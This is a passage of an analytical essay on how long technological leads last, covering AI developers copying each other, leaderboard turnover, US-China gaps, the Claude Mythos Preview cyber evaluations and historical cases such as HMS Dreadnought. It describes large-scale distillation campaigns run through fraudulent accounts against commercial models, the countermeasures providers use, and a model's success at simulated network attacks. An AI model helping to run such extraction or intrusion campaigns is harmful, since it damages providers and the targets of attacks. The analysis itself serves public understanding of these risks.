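Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether developers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power could keep up by copying them. Large developers can copy others in many of the same ways. They read academic papers and can study other people's open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but OpenAI also hires researchers from universities. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, even after adjusting for lower prices in China. The leaders may therefore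 gain more knowledge from staff moves than they lose.

A developer that keeps its methods secret still reveals that they work, unless it hides the product as well. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first had shown it was possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers produced reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less computing power.

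A developer that knows something is possible still has to do a good deal of work to achieve it. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two of the Chinese developers with less computing power, use much more of it for experiments than for final training runs. They would not need to if they could copy a finished training method.

Spies can shorten that work but not eliminate it. The Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project and, as Kokotajlo notes, still needed four more years to make its first bomb. Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would be quicker because a thief with enough chips could run the finished system almost at once, without knowing how the developer had made it. But the weights do not include the training methods, so the thief would still have to work out how to build the next version. Those who steal program code may need months to learn to use it as skilfully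 as the people who wrote it, which may be too long in a fast race.

### Britain's export bans

Eighteenth-century Britain tried to keep a whole industry's knowledge at home. In 1719 Parliament, worried about losing iron founders and watchmakers, forbade craftsmen to emigrate to France or other rival countries and penalized anyone who tried to entice them. There were few reliable textbooks or journals, so the best way to steal an innovation, according to a history published by Grove Atlantic, was to bribe a skilled workman to leave his employer.

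John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuart kings, spent decades acquiring English industrial knowledge for the French government. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how he gathered details of manufacturing methods, obtained samples and tools, and persuaded experienced workers to move to France. Parliament responded with further laws against exporting essential machines and against skilled workers travelling abroad. After the middle of the eighteenth century, foreign spies mostly sought the new textile machinery.

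Britain's bans on exporting machinery did not work. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, traces the policy from 1780 to 1843 through Board of Trade records and finds that it became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the great ingenuity of officials. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a commentary on Jeremy's article, reports that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could even buy insurance. According to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, many manufacturers also opposed the bans because they drove away customers and gave foreigners a reason to develop their own machines.

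Samuel Slater's case shows why the policy was so hard to enforce. As an apprentice in the English cotton industry, he memorised the designs of its machines. He emigrated to the United States at 21, adapted the designs to American conditions and eventually owned 13 spinning mills. A customs officer searching his luggage for drawings would not have found the designs he had memorised. People like Slater were valuable because foreign buyers who had only the machine, or only the plans, often couldn't make much progress. Grace's Guide notes that foreign countries wanted experienced British engineers and workers to come in person.

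Kokotajlo thinks AI companies can keep their secrets better than Britain did, because Britain would have had to keep them for 30 years across an entire economy, whereas an AI company would have to keep them for a few years inside one organisation. That is a fair point about leaks through employees and blueprints. But unlike a cotton mill, an AI company makes its money by answering millions of questions a day, and those answers can reveal some of its knowledge.

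### Copying from a product's answers

A developer can send thousands or millions of questions to a rival's AI system, keep the best answers and train its own system to produce similar ones. People in the industry call this distillation. The word originally described a more precise technique, in which the student system learns the probability its teacher gives to every possible next word. Nathan Lambert, who helped to build the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that customers of commercial systems see only the answers, not those probabilities.

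Distillation can be done on a small scale. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In one project from 2024, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

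Recent accusations concern far larger operations. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. It later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges from April to June 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* stresses that these are Anthropic's allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts.

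In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* accused six developers of such campaigns and called distillation the "critical core" of their work. China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said American companies had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*.

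The advisory makes a good case that the copying was extensive, but is less convincing about its effects. It lists Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, which came out in February and August 2025, among the American models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. Neither could have helped train the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, though they might have contributed to later versions. The agencies also claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to affect K3.

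### How much distillation helps

Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems. Among smaller models distilled from R1, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, one with 7 billion scored 55.5 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. The savings in computing power were enormous on some tests and much smaller on others. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation lets a developer use several times less computing power, but not ten times less.

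Developers can copy enough text from another model to matter. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Olmo 3 used 20 billion at a comparable stage of its training. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. But quantity is a crude measure, since training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the model being trained worse.

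Distillation also seems to matter less than it used to. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, receiving a reward when it succeeds. The system has to practise on its own attempts, and another system's answers can't replace them. Lambert thinks copied answers are most useful for getting started in a new field, and that most of the work still remains after that. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise argues that losing access to American models would not greatly slow Chinese developers.

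Copies may also look better than they are. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) explains that a system trained to imitate another does badly on long tasks. Once it makes a mistake, its teacher's examples may not cover the situation it is in. The teacher learned by trial and error, so it has practiced recovering from its own mistakes.

Suppose both systems make a serious mistake in 1 percent of steps, the copy never recovers, and the original recovers nine times out of ten. On a 10-step task, the copy succeeds about 90 percent of the time and the original 99 percent. On a 300-step task, the copy succeeds 5 percent of the time and the original 74 percent. A benchmark of short tasks would show the gap almost closed.

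These limits make it doubtful that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers have kept close to American ones. A US official told Reuters that the US government believes it is, but two people familiar with the developers' work said that engineering, algorithms and data had also contributed. The number of copied answers cannot settle this because it shows how much effort the developers put into copying, not how far they would have got without it.

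Copying alone is also a poor way to overtake a leader, though a model occasionally surpasses the one it learned from. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet was once ahead of its larger Claude Opus, and he attributes this largely to distillation within the company.

Even an imperfect copy can hurt the leader commercially. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) analyses a small firm that copies a larger firm's model and charges less because it has saved on data. If an authority can reliably detect the copying, a large enough penalty stops it. The larger firm can also distil its own model into a cheaper one and, under some conditions, drive the smaller firm out of the market.

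Detecting the copying is the difficult part. According to Anthropic, a single reselling network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' questions with those of ordinary customers. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that some developers instead buy records of other people's conversations. In those cases, the original user may have done nothing suspicious.

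Providers can make copying less rewarding. Many hide the reasoning behind an answer because that reasoning is especially useful for training. The American agencies also suggest varying the answers or quietly sending suspected copiers to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

### Whether leaks speed up with research

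Suppose a follower learns of a leader's discoveries only through leaks, on average six months after they are made. If the leader makes 50 discoveries a year, it has about 25 secrets at any time. If it makes 500, it has about 250. But if leaks also become ten times faster, each secret lasts only about 18 days and the leader is back to about 25. Faster research therefore increases the number of secrets only if leaks don't speed up as much.

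In 2019 Kokotajlo expected leaks to become only slightly more frequent, because people would still work in ordinary companies and governments and a spy would still need time to gain an employer's trust. He said he was not particularly confident and wanted someone to study the question in depth. In the discussion of *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he still thought slow leaks would help a leader but was unsure whether they would help enough to offset the shrinking of its clock-time lead.

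Distillation is evidence against him, since it depends much less on human spies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The American agencies describe software that automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one. Better AI could speed up copying further, although it could also help providers detect it.

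Epoch AI points out that even a developer that understood the leader's innovations on the day of release would have to train a new model, which might take three months. If the leader's software efficiency is doubling every month, the new model will be badly out of date by the time it is finished.

A leader could also stop selling access to its best system and use it only for its own research, which would leave distillers with nothing to copy. Lambert doubts that any leading developer will stop selling access soon, because the business is too important. If AI systems did most of the research, fewer employees would know secrets worth selling, but more of those secrets would be in computer files, and an intruder might steal years of discoveries at once.

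## How long leads between AI developers have lasted

Between February 2024 and June 2026, no AI model kept the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for as long as 100 days. Epoch AI took every model that beat all earlier ones on its release and counted the days until another model beat it. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. That was the first of 17 leading models up to June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks each. The six longest turns at the top were:

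| Model | Developer | Reached the top | Days at the top | Next leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 98 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 96 | o1 (OpenAI) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 | o1-mini (OpenAI) |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 61 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) |
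| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | 58 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |

Three of these six models lost the top place to a newer model from the same company. OpenAI therefore led for 194 straight days from September 2024, first with o1-mini and then with o1. Epoch AI's published release dates and scores imply that OpenAI also led from June to November 2025, and from December 2025 until at least June 2026. Anthropic would have taken the lead in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, but on the same day OpenAI released a model that scored 0.3 points higher. Seven weeks is a fair estimate of how long a model keeps the top place, but a company can keep it for about six months.

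Many of the margins were tiny. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, each with a margin of error of several points. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change at the top, and notes that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically clear increases. The top score rose by about 11 points between August 2025 and April 2026, or roughly 16 points a year. At that rate, it rises about two points in seven weeks.

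The lead has kept changing since then. Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By 23 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had tied with Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). By Thanksgiving, OpenAI and Google had both released new models again.

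Which company leads also depends on the kind of work, and that autumn a mathematician, a programmer and a casual user could each have named a different one. Astra set a record for mathematics on Epoch AI's index, but Fable 5.1 beat it in software engineering by 167 to 164. In mid-October, Gemini 4 Argon came first in a ranking based on users' votes.

### How far behind open-weight models are

A developer that never leads may still be close behind. Open-weight models are useful for measuring this gap because outsiders can examine them freely. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 is four months, or 8 points.

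The usual way to calculate a lag is to look backwards from a release. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, defines it as

lag = D − T,

where D is the date when the open model came out and T is the earliest date when any closed model had scored at least as well. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis index. On Epoch AI's scores from June, the first closed model to beat GLM-5.2 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out seven months earlier. The same model is thus either three months behind or seven, depending on the index.

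A lag is also shortest on the day of release. Suppose an open model released at the start of June matches the closed frontier of early March, and no better open model appears until October. Users of open models are three months behind at the start of June and almost seven months behind at the end of September. This may explain an oddity in Epoch AI's figures, since 8 points is about six months of progress at the recent rate, not four.

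A small lead in computer security could do unusual damage, so it is worth measuring separately. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave open and closed models the same 70 short tasks and several simulated attacks on computer networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the simulations. The lag for open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

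Other estimates put the followers slightly further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a lag of six to seven months on computer security in October 2026, using the newer GLM-5.3. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. These findings are compatible, because a model can be only a few months behind and still much weaker if the leading models have just improved sharply.

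Followers' models are often far cheaper to run. One long attempt at AISI's simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro performed worse than the other two, but $85 would pay for about 70 attempts with it.

### The gap between the United States and China

Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 came from an American company. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China, so this lag overlaps with the open-weight lag. The seven-month average is longer partly because it includes the early years, when followers took more time to catch up.

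Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Index Shows GPT-5.4 Pro Leads* argues, by contrast, that the gap has effectively closed. It cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index as showing that American and Chinese models have traded places several times at the top of performance rankings. It also puts Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni within three points of the best American models on Epoch AI's scale. That three-point gap is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's scores from June 2026, which put Alibaba's later Qwen3.7-Max eight points behind GPT-5.5 Pro.

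Part of the disagreement could come from what the rankings measure. On the website Arena, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. ITHome's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Argon first with 1,525 points in mid-October and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, sixteenth with 1,488. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, the expected share of votes for a model that is d points ahead is

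1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A 37-point lead means that users would prefer the first-placed model to the sixteenth 55 percent of the time. These votes are good evidence of which chatbots people enjoy using, but many of the questions are too easy to separate the models. Two models that tie on ordinary questions may perform very differently on a week of difficult programming.

Epoch AI's estimate is therefore the better guide to a lead that might shift power between states. But it relies mostly on public tests, and a follower can train for those without becoming equally good at everything else, so the true gap could be longer than seven months.

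### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest recent example of a sudden lead is Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model had completed it before. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6.

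A long chain of steps can make a modest improvement look like a jump. If an attempt ends at the first failure, a model that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time finishes all 32 steps in about 3 percent of attempts, while a model that succeeds 96 percent of the time finishes in about 27 percent. But the jump in how often attacks succeed is still real. Yudkowsky's argument about thresholds applies here, since an attacker who gets three-quarters of the way may gain nothing.

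The simulated network was an easy target because it had no defenders watching for intruders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation. The model did not complete a separate simulation of an industrial system.

Anthropic withheld Mythos from general sale and gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before others found them. The partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so the newcomer's lead first benefited some of the world's most powerful incumbents. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the number of serious software flaws disclosed in June was more than 3.5 times the record from before Mythos. Not every disclosure came from Mythos, but the timing suggests that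 defenders used their head start.

According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, governments wanted someone other than Anthropic to verify its claims. AISI was well placed to do so because it had early access to the model and had run comparable tests since 2023. Financial regulators also began asking for more information about frontier models. In June, an AISI official warned that open models might soon have similar abilities (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

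Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was already much smaller by then. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. A week later, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the 32-step simulation in 2 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that it scored 71.4 percent on the hardest short tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already available to everyone. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the promised head start for defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

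Anthropic may have stayed somewhat ahead. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. That difference is weak evidence, because two models that each had about a 50% chance of success per attempt would differ by at least that much roughly a quarter of the time. The newer Mythos Preview also finished the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence because no model had completed it before.

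Training a large model takes months, so OpenAI could not have built GPT-5.5 by copying Mythos Preview in 16 days. The two companies must have been working towards the same abilities at the same time. The Decoder reports that AISI believes skill at attacking computers increasingly appears as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, secrecy would do little to protect such a lead from a rival of similar size, which would reach the same skill while pursuing ordinary commercial goals.

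Smaller rivals took longer. A joint British and American test, described by The Decoder, found Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models on computer security. AISI had warned in July that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag did not predict how soon open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Sixteen days is therefore only the time that one well-funded competitor needed to release a comparable model.

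### DeepSeek R1

The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 caused at least as much alarm as that of Mythos Preview, although R1 never held the lead. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model. It came only four months after OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, whereas open-weight developers had needed more than a year to match GPT-4.

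R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI developers use, lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips than expected. Its shares recovered within months, and developers kept buying more chips.

DeepSeek surprised people by coming so close to the leaders with so little money. It threatened incumbents differently from Anthropic's lead in April 2026, which gave Anthropic something that others lacked, because it took away some of the leaders' ability to charge for what they already had. A company that expects to earn back the cost of a model over two years is in trouble if a rival sells something similar for a thirtieth of the price after four months.

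In practice, R1 did limited damage to American developers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that "no one actually used R1" for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but customers kept paying much higher prices for the best American models. Cloutier and colleagues think newer open models are a more serious challenge, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

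### What the leads did to Google and its challengers

ChatGPT is the best test so far of whether a newcomer's lead in AI can unseat an incumbent. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Google's managers had reportedly declared a "code red". Google's rival chatbot, Bard, made a factual mistake in its first advertisement in February 2023, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, added OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, to try to take Google's customers.

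Bing's share of searches barely changed, and annual revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent company, grew from $283 billion in 2022 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Google merged its two main AI research groups in 2023, and its Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on Epoch AI's index in March 2025. After Gemini 3 Pro also ranked first that November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly declared a code red.

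Google had unusual advantages for a company that was behind. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design on which ChatGPT depends, so it had little basic science to catch up on. It also had data centres, its own AI chips, billions of users and a very profitable business to pay for the effort. OpenAI's lead was mostly in knowledge and product design, which Google could learn faster than OpenAI could match Google's infrastructure, user base and profits. A newspaper or a small software company would have had a much harder time catching up.

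OpenAI and Anthropic did gain a great deal of commercial power, though. Both usually report annualised revenue, which is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. A fast-growing company's actual revenue over the past year is much lower.

OpenAI's chief financial officer said its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. Anthropic said its annualised revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August. The figures for 2026 are less certain. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, a figure that Cloutier and colleagues also use. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September that OpenAI's was near $70 billion.

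If these reports are right, Anthropic's revenue grew about 13-fold in a year, even though OpenAI's models topped Epoch AI's index for most of that time. Anthropic's advantage was in coding agents, and customers chose its models for programming despite OpenAI's small lead in overall capability. The general index alone would not have shown the largest commercial shift of the period.

The newcomers still depend heavily on the incumbents. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supply it with chips and computing power. Anthropic also sells Claude Fable 5.2 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Google competes with Anthropic, but because it also supplies the company and owns part of it, it profits from some of the sales it loses to Anthropic. Microsoft committed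 about $13 billion to OpenAI and held roughly 27 percent of the company after OpenAI's restructuring in 2025.

This dependence makes it harder for a newcomer to turn a lead into independent power. A cloud company could refuse to renew a contract or raise its price. Governments can also intervene. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, recalls that government directives forced Anthropic to withdraw earlier Fable and Mythos models. However, an incumbent that earns billions from a newcomer has less reason to restrain it, and when several suppliers compete for the same customer, each has less power over it.

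### Whether followers would keep catching up

Tests can hide a growing lead once models get almost everything right. An index like Epoch AI's treats a model's expected score on each test as an S-shaped curve, roughly

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 0.2, a model 20 points above the test's difficulty scores 98.2 percent, and one 30 points above it scores 99.8 percent. The second model is ten points better, but its result improves by less than two percentage points, which a few faulty questions could wipe out.

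When a test becomes too easy to distinguish the best models from one another, followers seem closer to the leader than they are until someone writes a harder one. AISI expects this to happen soon with its undefended networks. A test can also make a lead look larger than it is, as happened when Mythos Preview completed a test that earlier models had been getting closer to completing for months.

The public record also covers only models that developers have released or allowed others to test. If a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and a follower finishes and releases an equal one in August, the lag appears to be one month but is actually seven. Restricted products complicate the comparison further. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that these are the same model, but only approved organisations can use the version without strong safeguards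 on computer security and biology. Most customers can therefore buy only a less capable product than the one the leader has.

Automated research would be a larger break with the past, because the same lag in time means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If progress became ten times as fast, a seven-week lead would amount to more than 21 points instead of about two. That is more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out 14 months apart. It would then be much less reassuring that leaders replace each other quickly.

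The lag might change. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview quickly because it had similar computing power and had started work long before it saw the result. If several developers automated their research within weeks of each other, the lag could stay short. It would probably lengthen if one of them stopped selling its best system, used it to speed up its own research and had more chips than the others. Nothing like that has happened yet, so the past three years cannot show how long followers would take to respond.

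GPT-4's lead lasted almost a year because few companies had yet spent enough to compete. Leads became short only after several companies had invested billions of dollars. Long leads could return if the next generation of models became too expensive for all but one developer. An early sign would be one company keeping the top place through several rounds of releases while its margin grew. OpenAI kept the top place in the first half of 2026, but by June its margin over Anthropic was down to 0.3 points.

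## Leads that consist of machines, factories and weapons

OpenAI released a rival to Claude Mythos Preview 16 days after Anthropic announced it. Nobody could duplicate a new chip plant that quickly, even with the full drawings and help from the engineers who designed it.

A physical lead is usually slow to open as well as slow to close, because both the leader and its followers need materials for every unit they build. Unlike another copy of a file, which costs almost nothing, the thousandth tank needs about as much steel as the first.

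Rivals can also see a physical lead coming. Satellites photograph shipyards and building sites, whereas a company can hide a discovery on a few computers. An incumbent will usually get more warning of a rival's new arsenal than of a new algorithm, but it will also need more time to respond.

A new technology can lower or raise the value of what people already own. A better fighter makes older fighters worth less, and the strongest air force loses the most value because it owns the most of them. A better algorithm makes existing chips worth more, because each chip can do more work. Factories are in between, since a car plant can often switch to making tanks.

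### How long things take to build

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, estimates that a chip plant takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years. Advanced weapons can take longer. The United States chose Lockheed Martin to develop the F-35 fighter in October 2001, and the Marines declared their first squadron ready for combat nearly 14 years later, in July 2015. Much of that time went into design and testing, so a follower with stolen plans could be quicker, but it would still have to make or buy more than 300,000 parts for each aircraft.

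War greatly speeds up production. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compares how fast yearly output grew before and after several sudden rises in demand. A growth figure of 2.8 means that factories made 2.8 times as much each year as the year before.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
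| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |

Even with wartime urgency and unlimited government money, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

A follower's delay also depends on the factories it already has. Tesla's factory in Shanghai produced its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is about the fastest anyone can complete such a project in China, and that similar projects in most Western countries take at least two years. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. A country with many idle car plants could therefore catch up in making a new weapon much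 sooner than one that has to build factories first.

A shortage of small parts can limit robot production. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb, and the world's current supply is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. That is 30 times what manufacturers made in 2025, but a small number compared with how many people do physical work. If robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. These estimates assume that people still run the factories.

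### Software that runs on existing machines

Some military advantages need no new factories. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, gives the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone that a pilot flies from the ground. A version that flew itself would differ in its software but look the same from outside. An air force that already owned Reapers might upgrade all of them in weeks. Training the software takes a great deal of computing, much more than running it.

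Cyber operations avoid even more of the delay, because the attacker's computers and the victim's are already connected. A developer that trains a model with the skills of Mythos Preview can use it the same day, on chips it already owns or rents. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) observes that most of today's AI advances relevant to national security are in cybersecurity. Biology, codebreaking and electronic warfare may follow, but a new material or drug still has to be made in a factory.

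An attacker can destroy machines by hacking much more easily than it can acquire them. The computer worm Stuxnet may have broken about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant in 2009 and 2010, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, and Iran replaced them within months. A newcomer with a large lead in cyber operations could do enormous damage, but to govern a country afterwards it would need people or robots who follow its orders. It might get them by stealing money or taking control of existing weapons, so a lead in software is more dangerous when many machines are automated.

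### HMS Dreadnought

The battleship HMS *Dreadnought* made the rest of the Royal Navy, then the strongest fleet in the world, look outdated. Most earlier battleships carried four heavy guns and a mixture of smaller ones. *Dreadnought* had ten 12-inch guns, eight of which could fire to the same side. Gunners corrected their aim by watching where shells splashed, which was easier when all the splashes came from guns of one size. She was also the first battleship with steam turbines, which drove her at 21 knots when older battleships managed about 18.

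Britain's lead with the battleship *Dreadnought* was mostly in its shipyards and gun factories, since the idea for such a ship was already public. An Italian designer, Vittorio Cuniberti, had published a proposal for one in 1903, and the US Congress had approved two in early 1905. Japan began one before Britain did but could not get enough 12-inch guns, so it fitted smaller guns in some of the turrets. *Dreadnought* went to sea in October 1906, a year and a day after work on it began. The builders had stockpiled steel and used heavy guns that the navy had ordered for two other ships.

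Britain had around 40 older battleships and Germany about 20. Critics complained that Admiral Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, had thrown away this advantage by building a new type of battleship, of which Britain had one and Germany none. Fisher's defenders replied that someone else would have built such a ship anyway, and the Japanese and American plans suggest they were right.

Germany started building no battleships in 1906 while its designers worked out a response to *Dreadnought*. Its first dreadnought, *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, 34 months after the British ship. The new ships were too large for the Kiel Canal, which joined Germany's two coasts, and engineers did not finish enlarging it until June 1914.

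| Dreadnought battleships in service | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1906 | 1 | 0 |
| End of 1908 | 1 | 0 |
| End of 1909 | 4 | 2 |
| End of 1910 | 7 | 4 |
| End of 1911 | 10 | 7 |
| End of 1912 | 15 | 10 |
| End of 1913 | 18 | 13 |
| Start of August 1914 | 20 | 13 |

These figures leave out battlecruisers, which were faster and had thinner armour, though Britain led in those too. For more than two years, Britain's lead in dreadnoughts was a single ship. By the time it had enough to form a squadron, Germany's first dreadnoughts were almost ready.

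Other countries followed quickly too. The United States finished its first dreadnought in January 1910. Brazil's first, bought from a British shipyard, was finished the same month, so Brazil had a dreadnought before France, Italy or Russia. Buying weapons let a country with little heavy industry skip most of the work of catching up, although it still had to wait for the shipyard to build the ship.

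Britain was still ahead when war broke out in 1914, and it gained two more dreadnoughts by seizing ships its yards were building for the Ottoman Empire. But its lead over Germany had shrunk from about 2 to 1 in older battleships to about 1.5 to 1 in dreadnoughts. The new design gave Germany a chance to start again from near equality, but Britain had the money and shipyards to stay ahead. *Dreadnought* itself soon fell behind newer British battleships with 13.5-inch guns, which entered service in 1912.

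### Whether one ship could beat a fleet

Kokotajlo's comparison with the Industrial Revolution relies partly on the claim that a single new warship could defeat a whole fleet of older ones. A rule that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916 gives a rough test. If every ship can fire at the enemy throughout the battle, one new ship is an even match for n old ones when

f × t = n²,

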